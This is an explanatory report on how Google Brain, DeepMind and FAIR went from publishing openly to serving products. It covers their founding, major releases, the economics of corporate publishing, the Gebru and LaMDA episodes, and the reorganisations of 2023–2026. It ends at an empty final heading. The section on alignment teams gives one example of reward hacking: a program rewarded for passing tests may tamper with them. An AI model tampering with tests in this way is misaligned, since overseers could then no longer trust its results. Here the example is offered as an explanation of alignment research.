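# Google Brain, DeepMind and FAIR: from open research labs toward product units

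## What were Google Brain, DeepMind and FAIR?

Google Brain, DeepMind and FAIR were corporate laboratories that did a large part of the basic research in artificial intelligence during the 2010s. Google owned Google Brain and DeepMind, and Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, owned FAIR. All three worked mainly on deep learning, the branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A neural network consists of many layers of simple calculations, linked by numbers that training adjusts. For about a decade, the labs published much of their research, and rival firms could read it. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Google and Meta spent the next few years tying their labs more closely to products and restricting what researchers could publish more tightly.

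DeepMind and FAIR in their early years were fairly similar to university departments inside companies, but Google Brain was much less so.

### Google Brain

Google Brain began in 2011 with Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, both researchers at Google, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor visiting the company. Corrado described it in *Lessons in practical machine intelligence* as a three-person project to explore training neural networks at large scale. It was first based at X, the part of Google that incubates speculative projects, and Google paid for it from the start.

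The team announced its first well-known result in June 2012. *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012) reports that most neural networks until then had between 1 million and 10 million connections. The team's network had more than 1 billion, and its computation was spread over 16,000 processor cores in Google's data centres. The team showed the network still frames from YouTube videos for a week without telling it what they contained, and one of its artificial neurons came to respond strongly to cats. The headlines were about the cat, but the more useful finding was that the same approach beat the previous best accuracy on a standard image test by 70% in relative terms. This suggested that a very large network could use unlabelled data, of which Google had a great deal, to learn tasks that had until then required people to label pictures by hand.

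Dean and Ng were already working with other groups inside Google to apply the method to speech recognition. According to *Brain*, a page X later published about its former project, the team aimed from the beginning to move deep learning into everyday products faster. A company has some reason to make its past research sound practical, but the 2012 announcement supports this account. Late that year the team left X and became part of Google Research, the company's wider research division.

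According to Corrado, Google asked Brain to build software for deep learning at scale, do research, and put deep learning into real products. The product work was substantial. Dean (2017) wrote in *The Google Brain Team* that in 2016 members of Brain and the Google Translate team entirely replaced the algorithms behind Translate with a system that learned the task from end to end. But the researchers also had a good deal of freedom. In *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research*, Dean (2017) wrote that they set their own agendas, and that much of the team worked only on advancing machine learning in general, while product-focused research ran separately. Dean led the team and was writing on a company blog that potential recruits would read, so his account is partly an advertisement. Still, it shows that Google Brain was doing product work before ChatGPT, so any later change was in the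 balance between the two kinds of work and who got to choose it.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 as an independent company. Its investors included the venture capital firms Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures, and technology investors such as Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn. The founders wanted to build general AI, meaning a system that could learn almost any task. In a memo that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis recalled that many people at the time thought of this as science fiction. The founders began with old Atari video games, and by 2013 they had a program that learned to play from the pixels on the screen, without being given the rules, and outplayed people at Pong and Breakout.

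A laboratory with that goal and no product needed a rich backer to cover salaries and computing. Facebook was among the companies interested in buying it, but Google did, confirming the purchase in January 2014 without naming a price. Press reports at the time ranged from $400 million to $500 million, according to an AFP story, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). A higher figure is now in common use, and The Indian Express put the price at around $650 million in an August 2026 report on changes at the top of the lab.

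After the sale, Google, and later its parent company Alphabet, funded the lab, while Hassabis went on running it from London. Its mission stayed as broad as before. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, still described it as understanding and recreating intelligence in order to answer the world's biggest questions. DeepMind had a team called DeepMind Applied that worked with outside experts on practical problems, and the lab built a task-management app with a London hospital trust. But it became famous for AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one in March 2016.

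From 2014, Google owned two deep-learning laboratories with separate leaders: Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. It merged them into Google DeepMind in April 2023.

### FAIR

Facebook announced its laboratory, FAIR, on 9 December 2013 and put Yann LeCun in charge. The initials first stood for Facebook AI Research and later for Fundamental AI Research. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was personally involved in founding it, along with Rob Fergus and Serkan Piantino. Joelle Pineau, who later led AI research at the company, recalled in Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) that Zuckerberg travelled to NeurIPS, the field's largest academic conference, to recruit researchers.

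LeCun was a professor at New York University and continued to teach and do research there part-time. He had also seen a corporate lab produce both basic research and a working product. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) describes his work at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, which he joined in 1988. There he developed convolutional neural networks, which loosely imitate the way the visual system processes images. His system for reading handwritten digits was later used in bank machines that at one point handled between 10% and 20% of all cheques in the United States.

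Facebook funded the new lab, which opened in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, where the company has its headquarters. In the announcement, which AFP quoted in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013), LeCun said the lab had "the ambitious, long-term goal of bringing about major advances in artificial intelligence". That goal is very broad for a company to set its employees, and it includes nothing about social networks.

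Within five years FAIR had offices in eight cities. It shared work on image recognition with another Facebook group, Applied Machine Learning, and by 2018 it belonged to a larger organisation, Facebook AI, that covered everything from fundamental research to applied technology. FAIR's stated goal was to understand intelligence rather than make products, but products regularly used its research. In a post for the lab's fifth anniversary, Facebook said this goal had not changed and listed many uses of the lab's work inside the company. For example, fastText, a tool for classifying text, was running in 19 languages, and FAIR's image research helped describe photographs to blind users.

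### How machine-learning research reaches the public

Researchers in this field can publish their work in several ways, which make different things public. The next section discusses why the companies let their staff publish.

In much of computer science, a paper used to take about a year to reach its readers. High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google* paraphrases Dean as saying that a conference took six months to accept or reject a paper, which then took three more to appear in the proceedings. Machine-learning researchers mostly stopped waiting. They post a preprint, a finished paper that referees have not yet approved, on a public server such as arXiv, and within a week other groups have read it, implemented it and posted extensions of their own. Many preprints also go on to a conference. The main conferences are NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR, and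 acceptance there counts towards a researcher's reputation much as a journal article does in other sciences.

A paper is still only a description. The program and the trained model are separate objects, and a lab decides separately about each.

| Form | What the lab gives out | What an outsider can do with it | What the lab can still keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | A paper, before any outside review | Read the idea and try to rebuild it | Code, data, trained model |
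| Conference paper | A paper that referees have accepted | The same, with some assurance that experts have checked it | Code, data, trained model |
| Code | The program that trains or runs a model | Repeat or alter the method, given data and enough computers | Data, trained model |
| Model weights | The numbers a network has learned in training | Run and modify the finished model without paying to train it | Data, training code, details of the method |

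The labs made these distinctions themselves. Dean's *Large-Scale Deep Learning With TensorFlow* listed papers, the team's core software and implementations of its research models as different ways of spreading the team's work. Meta listed papers, code, models and demos. A demo reveals the least, because it lets visitors try the system without giving them access to anything inside it.

Anyone with an ordinary computer can run a small program from published code. But a university group that cannot afford to train a very large model may have little use for its code without the trained weights. This also makes "open" a poor yes-or-no label for a laboratory. A company could publish as many papers as ever but stop releasing its best models, or release weights while saying little about how it made them, and a count of papers would miss either change.

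### Three releases

The best-known contributions of the three labs reached the public by quite different routes.

*Attention Is All You Need*, published in 2017 by researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere in Google, introduced the transformer, a design for neural networks. The network weighs every word of a passage against the others instead of working through them strictly in order. The researchers built it for machine translation, but it became the standard design for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The "T" in ChatGPT stands for transformer. Most importantly, a well-equipped rival could learn how to build one from the paper. Google holds a patent on the design but has not enforced it.

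DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the folded shape of a protein, which biologists could otherwise determine only through slow laboratory work. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a regular contest in predicting protein structures, where it reached an accuracy comparable with laboratory methods. DeepMind released the software as open source in July 2021 so that scientists could run it themselves. A week later the lab announced predictions for nearly all human proteins, which let biologists look up a protein without running the program. In July 2022 it said it would release more than 200 million predicted structures, covering virtually every known protein.

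FAIR's PyTorch is an open-source framework, a set of software tools that researchers use to build and train neural networks. A few FAIR researchers began building it on top of Torch, an existing open-source library, and Facebook announced it at the beginning of 2017. In late 2018, Facebook called it the second-fastest-growing open-source project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and engineers from Google, Microsoft and Tesla gave talks at its first developer conference. Google Brain had released its own open-source framework, TensorFlow, in November 2015.

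Of the three, only Google's transformer paper gave competitors the central idea for a product that later threatened the company. Protein structures did not compete with Google's search engine. PyTorch arguably helped Facebook, because outsiders who learned it were learning the company's own tools.

### Alignment teams and responsibility teams

AI companies also employ people to study what could go wrong with their systems, and they do at least two different jobs.

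An alignment team researches how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. This is hard because developers train a system to score well on some measure instead of writing the goal into it directly, and the system can learn to raise its score in ways that defeat the purpose. For example, a program rewarded for passing software tests may learn to tamper with the tests. The team looks for training methods that avoid such failures and for ways to detect the ones that remain, often with a focus on systems more capable than any that exist yet. It mostly produces papers and techniques.

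A responsibility team works closer to release. It checks whether people could misuse a particular model the company wants to release, for instance to commit fraud, and whether the model treats some groups of users worse than others. It then recommends changes or limits, or advises against the launch. A model can fail this review even if it does exactly what its makers intended.

Google Brain's review of its work in 2016 shows an early form of the split, though within research. Dean put "AI safety" and fairness under one heading but described them as separate concerns. For safety he cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Brain researchers wrote with colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI to set out open research problems. For fairness he cited a method, tested on credit scores, for adjusting a trained predictor so that it no longer discriminates in one precisely defined sense.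 The division was unclear even then, since Dean counted protecting the privacy of training data as progress on safety, and many companies would now assign that work to the people who review releases.

Pressure to ship products could affect alignment teams and responsibility teams differently. Like Google Brain or FAIR, an alignment team works on long-term questions, and its results may not help the next product. A responsibility team is part of the launch process, so it has more to do when the company ships more models.

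### Timeline, 2010 to November 2022

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| 2011 | Dean, Corrado and Ng start Google Brain at X |
| June 2012 | Google Brain reports the network that learned to detect cats |
| Late 2012 | Google Brain moves from X into Google |
| December 2013 | Facebook announces FAIR, with LeCun as director |
| January 2014 | Google confirms that it is buying DeepMind |
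| November 2015 | Google Brain releases TensorFlow as open source |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| Early 2017 | FAIR releases PyTorch |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer paper |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 matches laboratory accuracy at CASP |
| July 2021 | DeepMind releases the AlphaFold 2 software |
| July 2022 | DeepMind announces the release of more than 200 million predicted protein structures |
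| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

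## Why did their owners let them publish, and how open were they?

Google and Facebook paid for research that their competitors could read for free. Companies in other industries had done the same for decades, and economists have a fairly simple explanation. Publishing has several modest benefits for a company and one potentially large drawback, which is that a rival may use the results.

### What a company gains and loses by publishing

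In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi list the usual benefits to a company of letting its scientists publish. Many researchers want to publish, so allowing it helps with hiring. Papers also give a company a reputation with investors, governments and customers, who would otherwise find it hard to judge how good its research is. A company whose scientists publish and attend conferences stays in touch with outside researchers, so it is quicker to notice useful ideas from elsewhere and adapt them. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity.

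A company also benefits from releasing its software, because outsiders who use tools such as PyTorch or TensorFlow find faults and write additions, and some later join the company.

The drawback of publishing is what economists call a spillover, a benefit that others draw from research they did not pay for. A spillover does a company little harm if it goes to a university, but it can hurt the company if it goes to a competitor. The standard example is Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. Its researchers invented the graphical user interface, which lets people operate a computer through pictures on a screen instead of typed commands, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from it. Xerox profited much more from the laser printer, which was closer to its main business.

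The decision for any one result then comes down to an inequality. The company should publish if

R + A + T > p × L

R is the value of the recruits and reputation that the paper brings, A is the value of what the company learns from outsiders because it published, and T is the value of wider use of its tools. Against these, p is the probability that a rival uses the result to take business away, and L is the profit the company would then lose. The result's value in the company's own products is left out because the company gets it whether or not it publishes, so that value can explain why a company pays for research but not why it publishes it.

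Suppose a company makes its money from a search engine, and its lab finds a better way for computers to process text. At first no other firm sells a product that competes with search, but then a rival launches one.

| | Before the rival enters | After the rival enters |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits and reputation (R) | $3 million | $3 million |
| Learning from outsiders (A) | $2 million | $2 million |
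| Wider use of tools (T) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total gain | $6 million | $6 million |
| Chance that a rival takes business (p) | 5% | 50% |
| Profit lost if it does (L) | $40 million | $40 million |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $2 million | $20 million |
| Decision | Publish | Keep it secret |

The research and the company's gains from publishing it are the same in both columns. The columns differ only in the rival, and that difference is enough to reverse the company's decision about whether to publish.

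The company could also publish the paper late and leave out the code. Suppose this lowers the chance of losing business to 10% and the total gain to $5 million. The expected loss is then $4 million, so the reduced version is worth publishing even with the rival in the market. This is one reason to expect a company under pressure to publish later and in less detail before it stops publishing.

### The evidence from other industries

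The hiring benefit is hard to measure because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Comparing different people can therefore hide the pay they give up for that freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. He compared the offers each person received, which holds ability fixed, and found that the jobs with more room for science paid less. The result held when he excluded academic jobs, which may pay less than company jobs for other reasons.

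*The Price of Silence*, a later study, used a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists to estimate how much extra pay they would want before taking an industry job that restricted publishing. The estimates varied a great deal from person to person, and some scientists would have given up publishing for nothing. People who valued publishing mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less compensation than people who cared about advancing knowledge, and those with more ability and better training wanted more. If AI researchers are similar, a lab trying to hire the very best people would save the most by letting them publish.

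Both studies are about life scientists, though, and AI researchers were in a very different job market. DeepMind spent £473 million on staff in 2019, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, and many of its researchers earned £1 million a year or more. These salaries alone don't show that publishing was unimportant to them, because the same people might have demanded much more to work in secret.

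For the cost side, the most useful study is by Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*. They start from a model of two competing firms, only one of which does research. An extra unit of research makes that firm's own inventions cheaper to produce. But it also makes the rival's inventions cheaper, and the rival's extra inventions eat into the firm's profit. So the firm keeps adding research until, for the last unit,

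saving on its own inventions = cost of the research + profit lost to the rival

If rivals get better at using the research, the right-hand side grows, and the firm normally does less research. But a firm that responds to a stronger rival by inventing more itself may want more research, because it now has more inventions that research can make cheaper.

They tested this on 3,807 American manufacturing firms and about 800,000 papers published between 1980 and 2015. Patents usually cite related earlier work, including scientific papers. The researchers counted a citation to a firm's paper as own use if it came from the firm's own patents, and as a spillover to rivals if it came from another firm's. Spillovers counted for more when the other firm sold similar products. Firms went on to publish more when their own patents had used their research, and less when rivals' patents had used it.

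A promising new field could lead a firm to do more research and its rivals to cite more of it at the same time, which would hide the damage. To address this, Arora and colleagues used differences in research tax credits, which change how much rivals patent for reasons unrelated to the science. In that version, about 0.63 of a citation from a firm's own patents offset the stock-market value lost to one citation from a rival. The ratio is rough because both effects have wide margins of error, and the researchers do not claim to have proved causation.

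They also found that papers cited in a firm's own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other firms' patents, compared with 0.1 for papers the firm did not use. Research that is useful to a company is usually useful to others too. This makes it difficult for a company to publish only the harmless results, keep the valuable ones, and still look like a leading lab.

For AI, I would trust the direction of these results more than their size. The sample contains only manufacturers, so it would exclude a search company or a social network. Patent citations would also miss a rival that simply read a paper and built a product.

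The longer trend is clearer. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 452,297 papers to publicly traded American companies and found that, among companies that published at all, the average number of papers fell by about 60% between 1980 and 2006. The average number of patents roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from new companies that published little, but companies with established research programmes also cut back, from about 19 papers a year to about 14 over a decade. Most of the decline was in papers that appeared in leading journals or were cited often. IBM published 1,212 papers in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

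A fall in papers could mean that companies did less research or that they hid more of it. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that in-house science had become less profitable for large companies, although they can't rule out other explanations. If research had simply become more expensive, the scientific knowledge a company already had should have become more valuable, much as existing houses gain value when building costs rise, but investors came to value it less.

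Google Brain, DeepMind and FAIR all started after this long decline. Their openness was unusual for large companies of the time and needs an explanation specific to them.

### Why publishing was cheap for Google and Facebook

For most of the 2010s, Google and Facebook had much to gain from publishing and little to lose. Deep learning was a young field, most of the people who understood it were at universities, and both companies wanted to hire them. LeCun kept his professorship while he ran FAIR, which would have been awkward at a lab that worked in secret.

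Google's revenue depended on advertising next to search results, and Facebook's on advertising in its social networks. A competitor could not take much of that revenue by reading a paper about image recognition or the game of Go, so p in the inequality was small. It probably looked small for the transformer as well, since the 2017 paper was about machine translation and no one was selling a chatbot that people might use instead of a search engine.

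The companies gave more generous reasons for publishing. In *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, from early 2023, Google's leaders presented papers, datasets and free software as ways to expand the field and help others build on the company's work. They also mentioned free access to computing hardware for scientists. These reasons are compatible with self-interest, because a larger field that uses Google's tools also supplies Google with recruits and ideas. Either motive would lead a company to publish while it had little to lose by doing so, so the open years don't show which mattered more.

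### What the labs kept back before 2022

The labs did not publish everything, even before ChatGPT. For months after AlphaFold 2 succeeded at CASP, biologists had strong evidence that protein structure prediction was largely solved but could not run the software on their own proteins.

Google went further with Meena, an experimental chatbot. Its researchers said in a 2020 paper that they had trained the program on 40 billion words from public social-media conversations. Google never let the public use it. OpenAI, often described as the more daring company, had also been cautious. It gave a version of its language model GPT-2 to researchers but initially held it back from the public because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text.

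### DeepMind's money and its attempt to become independent

DeepMind's freedom to publish also depended on its owner's funding. Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) reports from the lab's accounts that DeepMind lost £476.6 million in 2019, even though sales rose to £265.5 million from £102.8 million the year before. Those sales came largely from research and development work for its owner. Another Alphabet company cancelled a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind, including interest, and the lab's parent agreed to keep funding it for at least another year.

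In 2020 DeepMind made its first profit, £43.8 million, after its revenue more than tripled to £826.2 million. ITPro noted that DeepMind had given no specific reason for the jump, and that there was a suggestion of creative accounting. When a company's main customer is also its owner, the owner can largely decide whether it makes a profit, so the 2020 figure is weak evidence that DeepMind could have survived on its own.

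The founders had tried to protect themselves from this dependence. According to 9to5Google's summary of a report in the magazine *1843*, DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence the lab might create. These details came from a person familiar with the deal. The names of the board's members were not public.

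DeepMind's managers later wanted more than a contract and negotiated with Google for years over a new legal structure. The options included a partial spin-out and a structure like those non-profit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story. An ethics board would review the lab's work, but most of its members would be Google executives.

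Alphabet had obvious reasons to refuse. It had put billions into DeepMind, and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, had called AI the key to the company's future. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), DeepMind's managers thought no single corporation should control a technology as powerful as the one they were trying to build.

That is an argument about control, and DeepMind might not have published more if it had won. A lab worried about who might get hold of powerful AI could well have decided to publish less. But the failed talks left the decision with Alphabet, so DeepMind kept whatever freedom to publish it had only as long as Alphabet accepted the arrangement.

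### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

The best-known conflict over publication before ChatGPT was at Google in late 2020. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher there, had worked on a paper about the risks of large language models like Google's own. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Gebru said Google fired her because she refused to retract the paper and then complained about the matter in an email to colleagues. Google said it had not fired her and that her research was not rigorous enough.

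The two sides disagreed about how she left and whether the paper was good. But they agreed that Google had objected to it, so Google's researchers were evidently not free to publish whatever they liked.

Google's position has some merit, since a company has a legitimate interest in the quality of work that carries its name, and some internal review is normal in corporate research. But Gebru's paper criticised a technology that Google was developing, so the company may have been protecting its products rather than its standards. To find out, we would need to know whether Google held equally flawed papers with more flattering conclusions to the same standard. We can't determine that from a single dispute, or how many other papers Google stopped.

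The fight over the paper damaged Google's reputation as a place to do AI ethics research. Jeff Dean, then head of research, tried to show that the company was still committed to responsible AI, and in May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. Under the inequality, a company should respond this way if it fears that a fight over one paper will deter future recruits.

### Why Google published on chatbots but did not release them

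Meena had started as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer. His team wanted to release it, at least in the limited way that OpenAI had released GPT-2, but Google's leadership refused. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, told reporters that leadership had cited Google's AI principles, seven commitments from 2018, particularly those on safety and fairness. Google's spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had held it back for various reasons over the years.

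Noam Shazeer, a Google Brain engineer who had helped develop the transformer, then joined De Freitas. They gave the program more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. From 2020 they tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not approve a public demonstration. When Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference in May 2021, he played two recorded conversations, in which the program answered as the planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, and the audience could not ask it questions.

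Google could publish a paper about a chatbot and still keep the chatbot itself private because a public release carried more risk. The paper would reach mostly researchers, who expect experimental systems to make mistakes, while anything offensive or false that a public chatbot produced would reach the general public under Google's name. Microsoft had learned this in 2016, when it had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into expressing support for Hitler. Language models also often invented facts, a particular problem for a company that people go to for correct answers.

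Google had more to lose than a start-up. Its parent company took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising, and current and former employees told the reporters that executives feared for that business and the company's reputation. OpenAI had no search engine to damage, so launching the same flawed chatbot could make sense for OpenAI but be a bad decision for Google, even if both companies cared equally about safety.

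Google's official explanation was that a research prototype is a long way from a product that people can safely use every day. Microsoft's experience gave this some support. After it added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023, users reported false and sometimes disturbing answers, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. But that same month Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which was partly based on LaMDA, and said it wanted testers to have it even though it might not be perfect. Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, but the most visible change was that a competitor had released one first. Until then, concerns about safety and about the search business had both been reasons to hold back, so it is hard to say how much each had counted.

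Google kept LaMDA in-house, but people who knew how to build it still left. Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, without promising to release their chatbot, but they left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which launched its own chatbots the following year. The inequality leaves out this kind of loss, which can happen even when a company refuses to publish a result, because the people who produced it can resign. Google had let its researchers publish, but De Freitas and Shazeer left because it refused to ship a product.

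Google invited several authors to test a writing assistant based on LaMDA, including the novelist Robin Sloan, who concluded that it was of little use to him. In November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, defended the company's caution in an interview for *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023). He said Google had been a leader in publishing AI research for others to build on, but that it would not be responsible to let people mass-produce material with such tools without any controls.

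## How did Google's two labs become one product-facing unit?

On 20 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and called the new unit Google DeepMind. Over the following years, Google moved its other model-building teams and its chatbot app into the unit. In August 2026, Hassabis handed daily running of the lab to a deputy who was also responsible for getting Google's AI models into its products.

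Google published most of its executives' memos announcing these changes, so it is fairly easy to work out which teams moved and when. The memos are less reliable evidence of motives, because executives know that investors and competitors, not just employees, will read them.

### The merger of April 2023

The merger took only one team out of Google Research. According to Pichai and Hassabis in *Google DeepMind*, Google Research kept its work on algorithms, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. James Manyika, who already ran Google's teams on technology and society, became its head.

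Hassabis became chief executive of the merged lab. Dean, who had led Brain, became Google's chief scientist and advised both Google DeepMind and Google Research. He reported to Pichai, who called the new role "elevated". Dean no longer ran a laboratory, but he led Google's most important AI projects. The first was a series of multimodal models, later named Gemini, which handle material such as images as well as text.

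In his own memo, which Google DeepMind published, Hassabis announced a scientific board to oversee the progress and direction of research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind since before Google bought it, would lead the board. Ghahramani, who had defended Google's caution about chatbots just before ChatGPT appeared, joined the research leadership under Kavukcuoglu. When the lab was formed, Hassabis also added a vice president of product, Eli Collins, to his own leadership team.

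Pichai and Hassabis both gave speed as the main reason for the merger. Pichai wrote that a single team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis wanted faster work, closer collaboration and simpler decisions. He also connected speed with safety, arguing that building general AI safely meant solving very hard scientific and engineering problems, and that the lab needed a better organisation to solve them. That is a reasonable argument for simplifying the organisation, but it is weaker as an argument for speed, since safety problems might also call for more time.

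DeepMind's earlier mission was scientific. In 2023 Hassabis still expected general AI to transform science, but he now wrote of working with Google's product divisions to deliver "AI research and products" to billions of people.

Neither man mentioned OpenAI, but in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Bloomberg's Alba and Love (2023) presented the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. The timing supports this interpretation, although a company might want to stop running two similar labs even without a new competitor.

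### The model-builders and the chatbot app move in

Some Google Research teams kept building AI models after the merger. In April 2024 Google moved all of this work into Google DeepMind, and Pichai gave two practical reasons for the move in *Building for our AI future*.

The first was computing power. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, and two teams each want to train a large model that would keep all of them busy for three months. If the teams share the chips equally, both models take about six months. If one team gets every chip, its model takes about three months, but nobody finds out whether the other team had the better idea. Concentrating the chips therefore makes more sense for a company that is in a hurry and fairly sure what it wants to build than for a laboratory that wants to try several approaches.

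Pichai's other reason was to give Google's product divisions a single place to go for models to build on. This made Google DeepMind the supplier of AI models to the rest of the company.

Google Research was left with computing systems (including quantum computing), basic machine learning and algorithms, and applied science. Pichai called this a "clear and distinct mandate" and praised the division's fundamental research. But the mandate was also smaller, because anyone who wanted to build a large model now had to do it in or with another unit. Google Research also lost some of its responsibility staff to Google DeepMind, and its teams for photography and for AI that runs on phones to a new division called Platforms & Devices.

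Six months later Google DeepMind took over the Gemini app, Google's consumer chatbot. The app's team had belonged to Knowledge & Information, the division that also ran Search and advertising. Pichai (2024) wrote in *The AI opportunity* that the move would shorten the feedback loop between the app and the models, get new models into the app faster and make post-training more efficient. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text and train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Knowing what people ask a chatbot and where its answers disappoint them helps with this work, so there was a research case for putting the two teams together. But the move also made Hassabis responsible for a mass-market product, which had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026.

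By then the lab also included the teams that serve outside developers, who build their own software on Gemini.

| Work | Earlier home | Later home | When it moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | Google Research | Google DeepMind | April 2023 |
| Other model-building teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind | April 2024 |
| Photography and on-device AI | Google Research | Platforms & Devices | April 2024 |
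| Gemini app | Knowledge & Information | Google DeepMind | October 2024 |
| Gemini developer teams | Elsewhere in Google | Google DeepMind | By August 2026 |
| Quantum computing and algorithms | Google Research | Google Research | Did not move |

### Kavukcuoglu becomes chief AI architect

On 11 June 2025 Pichai named Kavukcuoglu to the new post of chief AI architect and made him a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). His task was to bring Google's models into its products more quickly. A fuller version of the Reuters story adds that he would move from London to California and remain Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, still reporting to Hassabis in that role.

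Kavukcuoglu was a researcher himself. According to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026), he started DeepMind's deep-learning team and led the work behind DQN, which plays Atari games, and WaveNet, which generates speech. He had studied at New York University under LeCun, FAIR's first director.

His influence soon exceeded his position in the lab. In August 2026 Reuters interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development, for a story The Indian Express published as *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*. Four said that some of DeepMind's leaders lost influence in the months after his appointment, while he became the central figure in deciding Gemini's direction. Five said he had taken over supervising model development more than a year earlier. One said that Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who had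 come out of retirement to work on AI, backed him.

All of these people were anonymous, but Hassabis later said much the same in public when he stepped back, telling staff that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders "for a while". So the August 2026 change mostly formalized an arrangement that had existed for about a year.

### What happened to the AlphaFold team?

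DeepMind became famous by giving a dedicated team one hard problem and several years to solve it. The best-known scientific success of this approach was AlphaFold, for which Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

On 29 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that most of the original AlphaFold papers' authors had moved to other work within the past year. Almost a quarter of those who had been full-time at Google DeepMind had left the company. DeepMind confirmed the reassignments, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some researchers now worked on projects built around Gemini, and others on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics. Others had gone to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021.

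The departures work out to a modest yearly rate. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. If the Financial Times counted everyone who had left since then, the lab lost between 5% and 6% of these people a year, which most employers would consider low. The reassignments could have happened because the team had solved its problem and needed a new one.

Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads the lab's AI for Science team, gave a different explanation. He told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on "grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project, but that "the strategy has evolved." According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the lab is now also developing systems based on Gemini that can help scientists and may someday automate parts of their work.

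The older approach produced specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but isn't built for problems in other fields, such as physics. A system built on Gemini starts from a general model that might read papers, suggest experiments or write programs to analyse data in many fields, and every improvement to Gemini could make it better at all these tasks. But a general model may not be the best way to solve a particular problem, and DeepMind solved protein structure prediction with a specialised one.

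The Decoder concluded that DeepMind was abandoning its old approach. Kohli made a weaker claim, and the lab's fusion and genomics projects suggest that it still works on specific scientific problems.

The moves of a few leading researchers are harder to explain as a simple change of scientific method. Earlier in 2026, Jumper and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, had joined Code Strike, an internal team Google had set up to make its models better at programming, where Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead. They had helped solve a famous problem in biology and were now working on a weakness in Google's main product. The published accounts don't say who proposed the move, so they may have asked for it, but the company at least thought it was a good use of their skills.

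In June Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, where Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, were to join him. Anthropic had launched a product for biology and drug discovery earlier that year, so joining a rival AI company did not necessarily mean giving up science.

### The leadership change of August 2026

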